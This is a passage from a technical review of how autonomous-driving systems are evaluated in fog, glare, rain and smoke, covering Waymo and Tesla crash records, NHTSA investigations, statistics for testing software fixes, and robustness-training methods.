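Alpamayo-R1 outperformed OpenEMMA in both events in the simulator but did worse than it in both on the track. When a vehicle cut in, Alpamayo-R1's path was acceptable at all nine moments in the simulator but at only four on the track. An evaluator who used only the simulator would have chosen a different model from one who used only the track.

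These figures are too few to show which model is better. Each setting has one video per event, and nine moments from a single video are far from independent. A small difference in how the target moved on the track could account for much of the change. Although the test used a real vehicle, the models never drove it, so the test is open-loop. A one-second window may also miss braking that comes later.

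Feng and colleagues suggest using generated videos to screen many events, the simulator to study the failures, and the track to confirm the most important ones. This keeps the cost down, but it misses failures that would appear only on the track, because events the model passes in the earlier stages are never tested there. The track is also limited to events that its equipment and safety rules allow. The method has not yet covered bad weather, so it has not compared artificial fog with real fog in the same event.

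## What the crash records of deployed fleets say about rare conditions

Cars in regular service encounter real fog and glare, along with other drivers who react to both, so their crash records could help show whether a system that drives well in clear weather also copes with bad weather. However, most published figures combine all conditions into a single rate of crashes per million miles. That rate depends on how often a fleet encounters each condition as well as on how well it drives there.

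### How an overall rate combines conditions

The share of a fleet's miles driven in a condition is its exposure to that condition. If w is the exposure and r is the crash rate in each condition, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

In this hypothetical example, a software update halves the crash rate in clear weather but makes the car worse in degraded conditions:

| Condition | Share of miles | Crashes per million miles, before | Crashes per million miles, after |
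|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Degraded | 2% | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Overall | 100% | 1.08 | 0.65 |

The overall crash rate falls by 40 per cent although the degraded rate rises by 60 per cent, so the manufacturer could truthfully say that the update prevents two crashes in five. The degraded rate could rise almost sixfold, to 29.5, before the overall rate exceeded its level before the update.

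The result also depends on where the cars drive. In a city where 20 per cent of miles are degraded, the same update would raise the overall rate from 1.8 to 2.0. It would raise the overall rate anywhere that more than one mile in seven is degraded.

Publishing a separate rate for each condition would help, but it takes a long time to collect enough crashes. If each version of the software drove 50 million miles, a million of them would be in degraded conditions. Those million miles would produce about five crashes before the update and eight after, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. Even with 271 million miles on each version, the expected counts of 27 and 43 would be only borderline evidence of a change.

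### Waymo's record against human drivers

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest public record of driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. These are the rates of crashes in which anyone was reported injured:

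| Area | Driverless miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

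Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The gain varies by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for pedestrians, and 72 and 2 for single-vehicle crashes. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had about 169 and Waymo had 88.

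One likely reason is that other drivers rear-end the robotaxis. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports from all US operators of automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck other vehicles.

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the percentages depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo calculates that baseline from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported to the police. This last correction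 makes Waymo's reduction larger, but without it the overall reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Jang reports that the first covered 7.1 million miles and found rates 80 per cent lower for injury crashes and 55 per cent lower for police-reported crashes. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found reductions of 96 per cent for intersection crashes and 92 per cent for pedestrian crashes.

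Insurance claims also show a safety gain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

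An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large advantage. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. In San Francisco it was only 35 per cent lower, whereas Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on what counts as a crash and on the method.

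Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an automated car with nobody inside. These empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

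### What the Waymo record can't show

Waymo does not publish these results by weather or light. Avoiding bad weather could not plausibly explain an 82 per cent reduction, however, and this is the strongest argument for the results. If Waymo's cars drove only in clean conditions and were no safer there than human drivers, and those conditions made up 98 per cent of human miles, the other 2 per cent would have to produce about 83 per cent of all human injury crashes, at a rate of more than 150 per million miles. It is much more likely that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the conditions that make up most of the cars' driving.

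The same figures are also consistent with poor performance in a rare condition. Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes. If heavy rain accounted for 2 per cent of their miles and 40 of those crashes, the rate in heavy rain would be about 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the average human rate for all weather, yet the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

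Waymo says its current cities have no significant snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human baseline includes snow. The crash record therefore provides no evidence of how its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

Flooding may occur in these cities, but Waymo does not report it separately. Many failures would also not show up in the main outcomes, because a car that stalls in a flooded underpass may injure nobody and set off no airbag. Waymo has recalled software over faults in particular situations even though its overall crash rate is low.

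The evidence is more encouraging for a new city with similar roads and weather, since injury crashes were well below the human baseline in all five areas. However, early results can be misleading. The IIHS study put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4 per cent above the human rate, based on a small sample from its first months there. Waymo now reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human baseline, based on 21 million miles. The two figures measure different outcomes, but the first was too uncertain to predict much.

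The record also combines many software releases, and recent ones count for more because the fleet has grown. It compares Waymo with human drivers, not one version of Waymo's software with the next, so it can't show whether an improvement in clear weather carried over to rain.

One of Waymo's two reasons for not dividing the data further is that nobody has suitable figures for human driving. The available mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the human baseline even for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. This is a good reason not to publish a comparison with humans in heavy rain, but it doesn't prevent Waymo from publishing its own miles and crashes in heavy rain, which would be enough to compare its software versions.

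The other reason is that smaller groups give less certain results. This makes modest changes hard to detect, as the example of five and eight crashes shows, but it is less of a problem for large ones. If human drivers had 7.5 injury crashes per million miles in heavy rain and Waymo were 82 per cent safer there too, Waymo's cars would have one or two crashes in a million miles. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a difference that large. A million miles is less than half a per cent of what Waymo's cars have driven.

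### Suspending service in bad weather

An operator that expects an ice storm can take its cars off the road. This is a legitimate safety measure, and the operator should take it if ice lies outside the system's operational design domain. But while the cars are off the road, the fleet collects no evidence about how they drive on ice.

In the example at the start of this section, suspending service in degraded conditions after the update would lower the overall rate by 23 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.5, with no improvement in the software. The cars would cause fewer crashes, but the weakness behind the rate of 8 per million miles would remain, and that rate would no longer appear in the record. If the operator later extended its service into such weather, the earlier record would not show the risk.

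Crash records are harder to interpret when a fleet suspends service only in the worst weather. If it drives in drizzle but stops for downpours, most of its "rain" miles will be in drizzle, and an evaluator who saw a low crash rate in rain might wrongly apply it to a storm. The operator may also suspend service only after a storm has begun, so the few miles driven in heavy rain would come from the storm's first minutes.

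Suspensions can also bias comparisons with human drivers, because the human baseline still includes people who drove through the storm. The bias is probably small. If 2 per cent of human miles were in storms with five times the usual crash rate, they would raise the human rate by 8 per cent. Excluding those miles would reduce an apparent robotaxi advantage of 82 per cent to about 81 per cent. The public benefit of a suspension also depends on what passengers do instead. They avoid the risk if they stay at home, but if they drive through the snow themselves, any crash counts in the human record instead of the robotaxi's.

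Operators could make their records more informative by publishing when and where they suspended service, what triggered the decision, and how many miles their cars had driven in each kind of weather before the suspension. Readers could then tell whether the cars had few crashes in a given condition because they crash at a low rate or because they rarely drive in it. Even a few thousand miles in snow without a crash would set only a loose upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

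### Crash counts without miles

Waymo is unusual in publishing its driverless miles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. As IIHS points out, the order does not require them to report miles, so researchers can count the other companies' crashes but can't calculate how many happen per mile.

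*Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) divides crashes by weather and level of automation. Of 156 crashes involving vehicles with advanced automation, 82.1 per cent happened in clear weather and 6.4 per cent in rain. The small share in rain could reflect a low crash rate in rain or little driving in it. If the vehicles drove 3 per cent of their miles in rain, their crash rate in rain was about 2.2 times the rate in all other weather. If they drove 12 per cent of their miles in rain, it was half the rate in other weather.

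The same difficulty affects one of the few published results on light. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. In most matched situations, the automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to crash, but at dawn and dusk their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent. Low sun and fading light are plausible causes because they degrade camera images. However, the study had no mileage for dawn and dusk, so some of the difference could be due to the automated and assisted vehicles driving more at those hours. It also combined driverless cars with cars that a human supervises, which may fail for different reasons.

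### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A handful of crashes can show how a system fails, even if they are too few to establish a rate. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most important example for poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies only on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. At that time, Tesla introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

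In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and summarized its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The same day, in a second document with the same title, it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

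The investigation lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents. The conditions of concern include glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

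The alleged defect is therefore the failure to detect impaired vision and warn the driver in time. NHTSA is examining this as well as whether the cameras can see through fog. Without an early warning, a driver who could have taken over may reasonably assume that the car is still working properly. A failure to detect impaired vision is plausible, given how glare affected models' uncertainty scores in the tests by Mammen and colleagues.

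More warnings would not necessarily solve the problem. If visibility is poor 2 per cent of the time, and a detector recognises 90 per cent of those moments but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others, only about 27 per cent of its warnings are correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A developer then has an incentive to make the detector less sensitive or the warning less intrusive. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for the detector's counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

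FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that Tesla maintains FSD assists a driver who must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Tesla also says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Other public statements give a different impression. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions".

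Tesla has also said it solved the glare problem with "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data. Separately, it began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

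The nine crashes do not show how dangerous FSD is in fog. The 3.2 million vehicles include all those equipped with FSD, whether or not they used it in poor visibility, and nobody has published how many miles they drove in such conditions. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

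NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode, including FSD and manual driving, for every month since July 2024. These figures would make it possible to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for fog or glare, because NHTSA did not ask for mileage broken down by visibility. It also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances could be more informative than a crash rate because they can reveal a danger before a crash happens. For example, a car is going too fast if it needs 80 metres to stop but can detect a stationary vehicle only 50 metres ahead in fog.

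NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's 24 requests. These include requests for the detailed crash data, the software's change history, and material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The engineering analysis was still open then.

Public crash reports are unlikely to fill the gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly in use. This does not show that the system caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the circumstances.

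### The Zoox recall over smoke

Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its vehicles. NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how automated vehicles respond in emergencies.

Smoke is so rare on most roads that a serious weakness in driving through it would hardly affect a fleet's overall crash rate. If one mile in 100,000 were smoky and a car crashed once in every thousand smoky miles, smoke would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to the overall rate. Yet those smoky miles could be unusually dangerous, because firefighters and people fleeing a fire may be on the road.

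We can infer from the recall that Zoox recognised a problem worth correcting, but not how often its vehicles encountered smoke or how they compare with other companies' vehicles. Zoox does not publish its driverless miles, and a company that has issued no such recall may not have looked for the fault.

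## Testing a claimed fix before release

Before a company like Zoox releases corrected software, it has to test whether the correction works. "It is fixed" can mean three different things:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The cases pass | The new version handles the failures that someone recorded | Repeated runs of those cases with the old and new versions |
| The class is rarer | Failures of this type happen less often, including in variants nobody has recorded | Many independent new examples, some of them unlike anything used to develop the fix |
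| Total risk is lower | The new version causes less harm overall, with no serious new failures elsewhere | A comparison of both versions across the whole operational design domain, weighted by exposure and harm |

Suppose a robotaxi has driven into smoke from a burning car three times. Its developer could get it to pass tests of all three cases by teaching it to stop whenever it sees orange flames beside dark smoke. But the car might still drive into white smoke from a grass fire, so it would drive into smoke almost as often as before. It might also start braking on the motorway for orange signs near a steaming exhaust, which could increase the total risk.

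### Running the recorded cases again

Engineers need more than one run to establish even the weakest claim about a fix. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would see. Engineers then have to rebuild the scene in a simulator, and simulators do not always give the same result twice.

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 per cent of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky, partly because of bugs and the way the simulator draws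 its images. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) points out that results can also differ from one simulator to another.

If the old version fails in 30 per cent of runs of a rebuilt scene, it passes any single run 70 per cent of the time, so one pass by the new version is very weak evidence that the fix works. A version that was no better than the old one would pass nine runs in a row only 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The engineers also need to run the old version several times. If it never fails in the rebuilt scene, the scene does not reproduce the fault, and the new version's passes there are not evidence that the fix works.

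### How many passes are enough

To show that the whole class of failure is rarer, an evaluator needs new examples of it. If a system fails in a share p of such scenes, its chance of passing n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a perfect result is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 smoke scenes without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent. After 100 scenes, it could be 3 per cent. If the old version failed in 2 per cent of such scenes, 100 runs without a failure would therefore not show an improvement. For three scenes, the exact formula gives a bound of 63 per cent. Even that is too optimistic for the three recorded cases, because the developer built the fix around them.

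Requiring zero failures can reject a good fix. A new version that fails in only 0.5 per cent of smoke scenes has about a 22 per cent chance of passing 300 of them without a failure. It is better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures. With n scenes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

All these figures assume independent scenes. Developers often make a large test out of a small one by changing the colour of a car or moving a pedestrian half a metre. If a system passes one version of a scene, it will probably pass the others too. A rough correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent scenes that a test is worth:

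n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scene, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 300 smoke scenes are 10 scenes in 30 versions each. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19 independent scenes, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. If all versions of a scene always give the same result, they are equivalent to only 10 independent scenes, and the bound is 26 per cent.

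New scenes should also differ in kind from those the developer used, since a model can learn the particular corruptions in its training data. *RESBev* (2026) presents a method for making camera perception more robust, trained with fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack on the images. It tests the method on those five corruptions and on five not used in training: snow, darkness, noise, a failed camera and a third kind of attack. Good results on the corruptions not used in training are much better evidence that a class of failure has become rarer, although all ten are still artificial.

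### Comparing two versions on the same scenes

An evaluator can learn more from a test of limited size by running the old and new versions on the same scenes. Most scenes give the same result with both and can be set aside, leaving the informative ones, which the update either fixes or breaks. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) still uses it to measure what an update damages.

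In this hypothetical example, two updates each reduce the failures in 1,000 independent scenes from 50 to 35:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails, new version passes | 20 | 45 |
| Old version passes, new version fails | 5 | 30 |
| Both fail | 30 | 5 |
| Negative flip rate | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| p-value of the paired test | 0.004 | about 0.1 |

The paired test in the last row is McNemar's test. If an update made no real difference, each changed scene would be as likely to get worse as to get better. A split at least as uneven as the first update's 20 to 5, in either direction, would then have a probability of only 0.004. The second update's split of 45 to 30 could easily be chance. An evaluator who compared only the totals, as if they came from separate sets of scenes, would get a p-value of about 0.1 for both updates.

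The second update also needs a closer look because it fails in 30 scenes that the old version handled safely. Some of these failures may be due to random variation between runs, which the evaluator can check by running the old version twice and counting how many results change. Others may have something in common. For example, training on local traffic rules raised one model's overall score by 16 points but made it worse at perception questions from China.

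### A real fix can raise total risk

Suppose 1 per cent of a car's driving is in fog. An update halves its failure rate in fog, from 8 to 4 per cent of scenes, but doubles its failure rate in clear weather, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. In 10,000 scenes with the usual mix of weather, failures in fog drop from 8 to 4, but failures in clear weather rise from about 10 to 20, so total failures rise from about 18 to 24.

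A test set made mostly of fog would miss this. Even a test with 1,000 clear scenes would probably miss it, because the expected number of failures rises only from one to two. With separate scenes for each version, an evaluator would need about 23,500 clear scenes per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A paired test can need fewer, but the strongest of the three claims will always require the most scenes to test. Failures also differ in severity, so counting them only roughly measures total risk. An unnecessary stop in an empty street should count for far less than hitting a pedestrian.

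### Training on corrupted data

The simplest way to prepare a model for bad conditions is to train it on them. Developers add a corruption to copies of clean images, keep the original labels, and train the model on both sets. In *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared several ways of doing this for a small network that recognises traffic signs.

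One method, AugMix, blends general-purpose alterations of an image without imitating any particular weather. The others use a generator, a second network that has learned to add realistic rain or snow. The simplest of these adds one random example of rain to each image. A more demanding one searches for the rain that most confuses the sign recogniser and trains on that. These are the accuracies in the heaviest rain, averaged over five training runs:

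| Training | With light generated rain | With heavy generated rain |
|---|---|---|
| Random rain | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Most confusing rain | 70.2% | 62.8% |

In heavy rain, a network trained only on clean images scored 57.9 per cent, and one trained with AugMix scored 29.7 per cent. A developer who added AugMix as general protection against bad weather would have made the network far worse in such rain. The researchers did not use AugMix's original training objective, so its score may understate how well the method can perform.

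Training on light rain worked better in heavy rain than training on heavy rain did. In snow it was the other way round, so a developer can't assume that training on the worst conditions covers everything milder or equally bad. Finding the most confusing rain takes about ten times as much computing as adding random rain. It added 4.1 points after training on light rain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2), so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. These results come from a very small network and images only 32 pixels wide, and large driving models may respond differently.

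### What a gain in one condition can cost in another

The AugMix result is an example of how protection against one corruption can make a model more vulnerable to another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens. Any image is a sum of broad patterns, such as the change in brightness from sky to road, and fine ones, such as edges and texture. Random noise disturbs the fine patterns most, whereas fog and low contrast mainly affect the broad ones. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns, which is a disadvantage in fog.

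Filtering fine patterns out of images before the network received them improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it in fog and low contrast. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small alterations designed to mislead it, cut accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

Training a network on a poor imitation of a condition can make it perform worse in that condition. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" that disturbed broad and fine patterns in the same proportions as the benchmark's artificial fog, but at random. Training on it reduced accuracy in the lightest fog from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent and in the heaviest from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. A developer could have described this as training for fog even though it made the network much less accurate in fog.

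*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that training against noise can also considerably reduce accuracy on clean images, because the network stops using fine detail that would have helped. But such losses are not inevitable. Training on real bad-weather photographs from Switzerland did not make HRNet worse in clear weather, and training with a more varied set of alterations improved accuracy under nearly all the corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested.

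A method can also fail for one type of object while helping most others. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains lidar detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. This improved performance under corruption except when a detector called PointRCNN was used to detect pedestrians on one dataset, where average precision fell from 4.19 to 3.87. The drop itself matters little, since a detector with a score of 4 is nearly useless either way. But evaluators should not accept an average over all objects in place of separate results, least of all for pedestrians. The test also used the same six kinds of corruption as the training, all at one severity, so it shows little about other kinds or severities.

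Large pretrained models can forget more during additional training because they start with more general knowledge. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the driving model RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B, the general model it was built from, had recognised. They collected 1,000 images of rare scenes to measure such forgetting. Retraining all of a model's parameters caused the most forgetting, and training on a single dataset caused more than training on the same amount of data from several. Changing only a few parameters preserved more knowledge but taught the model less about driving. A developer who fine-tunes a model to correct its behaviour in smoke should therefore also test it on rare objects in clear air.

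### Adapting to a new domain

In domain adaptation, a developer further trains a finished model on data from the place or condition where it will operate. In supervised adaptation, the data include the paths that human drivers took, so the model can learn from them directly. Unsupervised adaptation uses only the images and needs another training signal.

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for both. It stores 7,168 example paths, each linked to a learned description of the kind of scene it suits. For a new scene, RoCA finds the most similar descriptions, combines their paths into a prediction, and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The planner then trains to match the predicted path, with less weight given to uncertain predictions. When human paths are available, the planner learns from those too.

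They tested this on nuScenes images that they had artificially darkened, using the planner SparseDrive. The test was open-loop:

| Version of the planner | Mean path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.577 m | 0.145% |
| Ordinary supervised adaptation | 0.547 m | 0.228% |
| RoCA, unsupervised | 0.531 m | 0.098% |
| RoCA, supervised | 0.526 m | 0.090% |

Ordinary supervised adaptation, which Yasarla and colleagues included for comparison, brought the planned paths closer to the human ones but raised the collision rate by more than half. This can happen because path error is averaged over every scene, while a shift of a few centimetres can make a path clip a parked car. A developer who reported only path error would have presented this version as an improvement.

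However, the test is too small to show that adaptation made the planner more dangerous. It has about 6,000 samples, so the two rates correspond to roughly 9 and 14 collisions. The strongest evidence of harm would be if all nine original collisions remained and five new ones appeared, but even then a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. If the two versions collided in entirely different samples, the p-value would be 0.40. The samples are also not independent, since they come from about 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. On the 689 samples in which the car had to turn, the same adaptation slightly reduced both path error and collisions.

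RoCA's advantage over the unadapted planner, about 5 collisions against 9, is equally uncertain. But its supervised version also had the lowest path error and collision rate under motion blur and in transfers between Boston and Singapore, so the results together are more persuasive than the low-light result alone.

### Adapting during use

Domain adaptation requires the developer to know in advance what the car will meet. Test-time adaptation instead changes the model while it is operating, without any labels. P²-TTA, the method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, repeats these steps as new images arrive:

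1. It measures how undecided the model's perception is. A probability of 0.5 that an object is a car counts as very undecided, and 0.99 as hardly undecided at all.
2. It compares where the model's previous plan would have put the car by now with where the car actually is.
3. It adjusts a few parameters to reduce both quantities. In UniAD, a planner with 132 million parameters, it changes about 30,000.
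4. It limits how far these parameters can move from their recent average.
5. It keeps the adjustment only if it would have made the previous plan more accurate, and otherwise undoes it.

The results are given as recovery rates, the share of the loss caused by a corruption that a method wins back. For an error or a collision rate, where lower is better,

recovery rate = (corrupted score − adapted score) / (corrupted score − clean score)

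Under severe image noise, P²-TTA recovered on average 36.4 per cent of the lost path accuracy and 30.0 per cent of the lost collision performance across six planners on nuScenes. Across seven planners on NAVSIM, it recovered 9.3 per cent of the lost score. Four individual results show why these averages need care:

| Planner and measure | Clean | Corrupted | Adapted | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
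| UniAD, path error | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 1.25 m | 29.5% |
| CoIRL-AD, path error | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 0.63 m | 94.8% |
| DiffusionDrive, NAVSIM score | 88.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 8.1% |
| DriveVLA-W0, NAVSIM score | 87.1 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 30.0% |

CoIRL-AD lost only 2 centimetres to the noise, so recovering almost all of it was a trivial gain in absolute terms, but it counts as much in the average as any other planner. Without it, the average recovery of path accuracy is 24.7 per cent. Without DriveVLA-W0, which lost just one point, the average recovery on NAVSIM is 5.9 per cent. A recovery rate also doesn't show whether a planner performs well enough after adaptation. UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.95 to 0.72 per cent with adaptation, still about two and a half times its clean rate of 0.29 per cent.

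The nuScenes test is open-loop, which may favour this method in particular. The car's actual position in step 2 is where a human driver took it in the recording, so the model keeps receiving small corrections from a competent driver. On the road, the car would mostly follow the model's own plan, and if it followed a bad plan exactly, step 2 would show no error. On NAVSIM, the method also learned from recorded motion but could make only one adjustment before each plan, which may help explain its much lower recovery there.

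In a small closed-loop test on ten CARLA routes, all five planners got a higher driving score with adaptation. TransFuser++ collided on four routes instead of seven, but even if no route got worse, a change on three routes would have a p-value of 0.25. SparseDriveV2 collided on eight routes both with and without adaptation. When a planner was tested with several settings, the paper reports the best one, which inflates the results.

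Other experiments show where the method might do harm. When UniAD adapted using only the comparison with the car's actual position, its path error fell but its collision rate rose from 0.95 to 0.99 per cent. Combining both signals avoided this rise. The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. With typical errors of 4 metres in position and 10 degrees in heading, it recovered none of the lost path accuracy, although collisions still decreased. On clean images, adaptation slightly reduced both path errors and collisions on average, which is encouraging for total risk.

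### Practising on the test

*RoboDriveVLM* uses a different kind of test-time adaptation. Its model can plan a path from the cameras alone, from lidar alone, or from all its sensors together. The method selects the plan with the highest probability under the model and trains the model to match it. If fog has degraded the images more than the lidar data, for example, training on the lidar plan may help the model interpret the foggy images better.

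The model's collision rate was lower with adaptation than without it under all six sensor corruptions, for instance 0.14 rather than 0.17 per cent in fog. Path errors rose slightly under five of the six, the opposite of what happened with supervised adaptation in the dark. This supports reporting both measures, but the differences are again small. The test has 5,689 frames for each corruption, so the fog figures correspond to roughly eight collisions with adaptation and ten without.

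A more serious problem is that the model adapts to 32 samples of the test data before the researchers score it. It adapts without the correct paths, so it can't memorise the answers, but it does adapt to the same corruption and some of the same streets used in the test. With 250 scenes of about 23 frames each, 32 randomly chosen samples could come from as many as 13 per cent of the scenes. A car that enters a fog bank has no such samples to adapt to beforehand, so it must drive through the first moments unadapted.

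The researchers could correct this by taking the 32 samples from separate recordings and scoring every frame of the test. They could also adapt the model to one corruption and test it on another. Until then, the results are fair evidence that a model can improve after adapting to a sample of the problem, but weak evidence of how it would perform when conditions change suddenly.

### Discounting a bad sensor

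A car with several sensors may not need to adapt at all if it can tell which data to distrust. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), software damages camera and lidar data in 13 ways, including mud on the lens and a blocked sector of the lidar. It also records exactly which parts it has damaged and how badly. One network for each sensor learns to estimate an uncertainty V for every small area, or cell, of its data, with higher values where the damage is worse. The system then multiplies the information from each cell by

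weight = trust in the sensor × e^(−ηV)

where η is a positive number that the system learns. With η = 1, a cell with an uncertainty of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of its weight, while one with an uncertainty of 3 keeps 5 per cent. A patch of mud therefore doesn't force the car to ignore the rest of the image. The trust in each sensor depends on how uncertain its better cells are, and it never falls below 0.15, so that a mostly damaged sensor can still contribute a traffic light or a lane edge.

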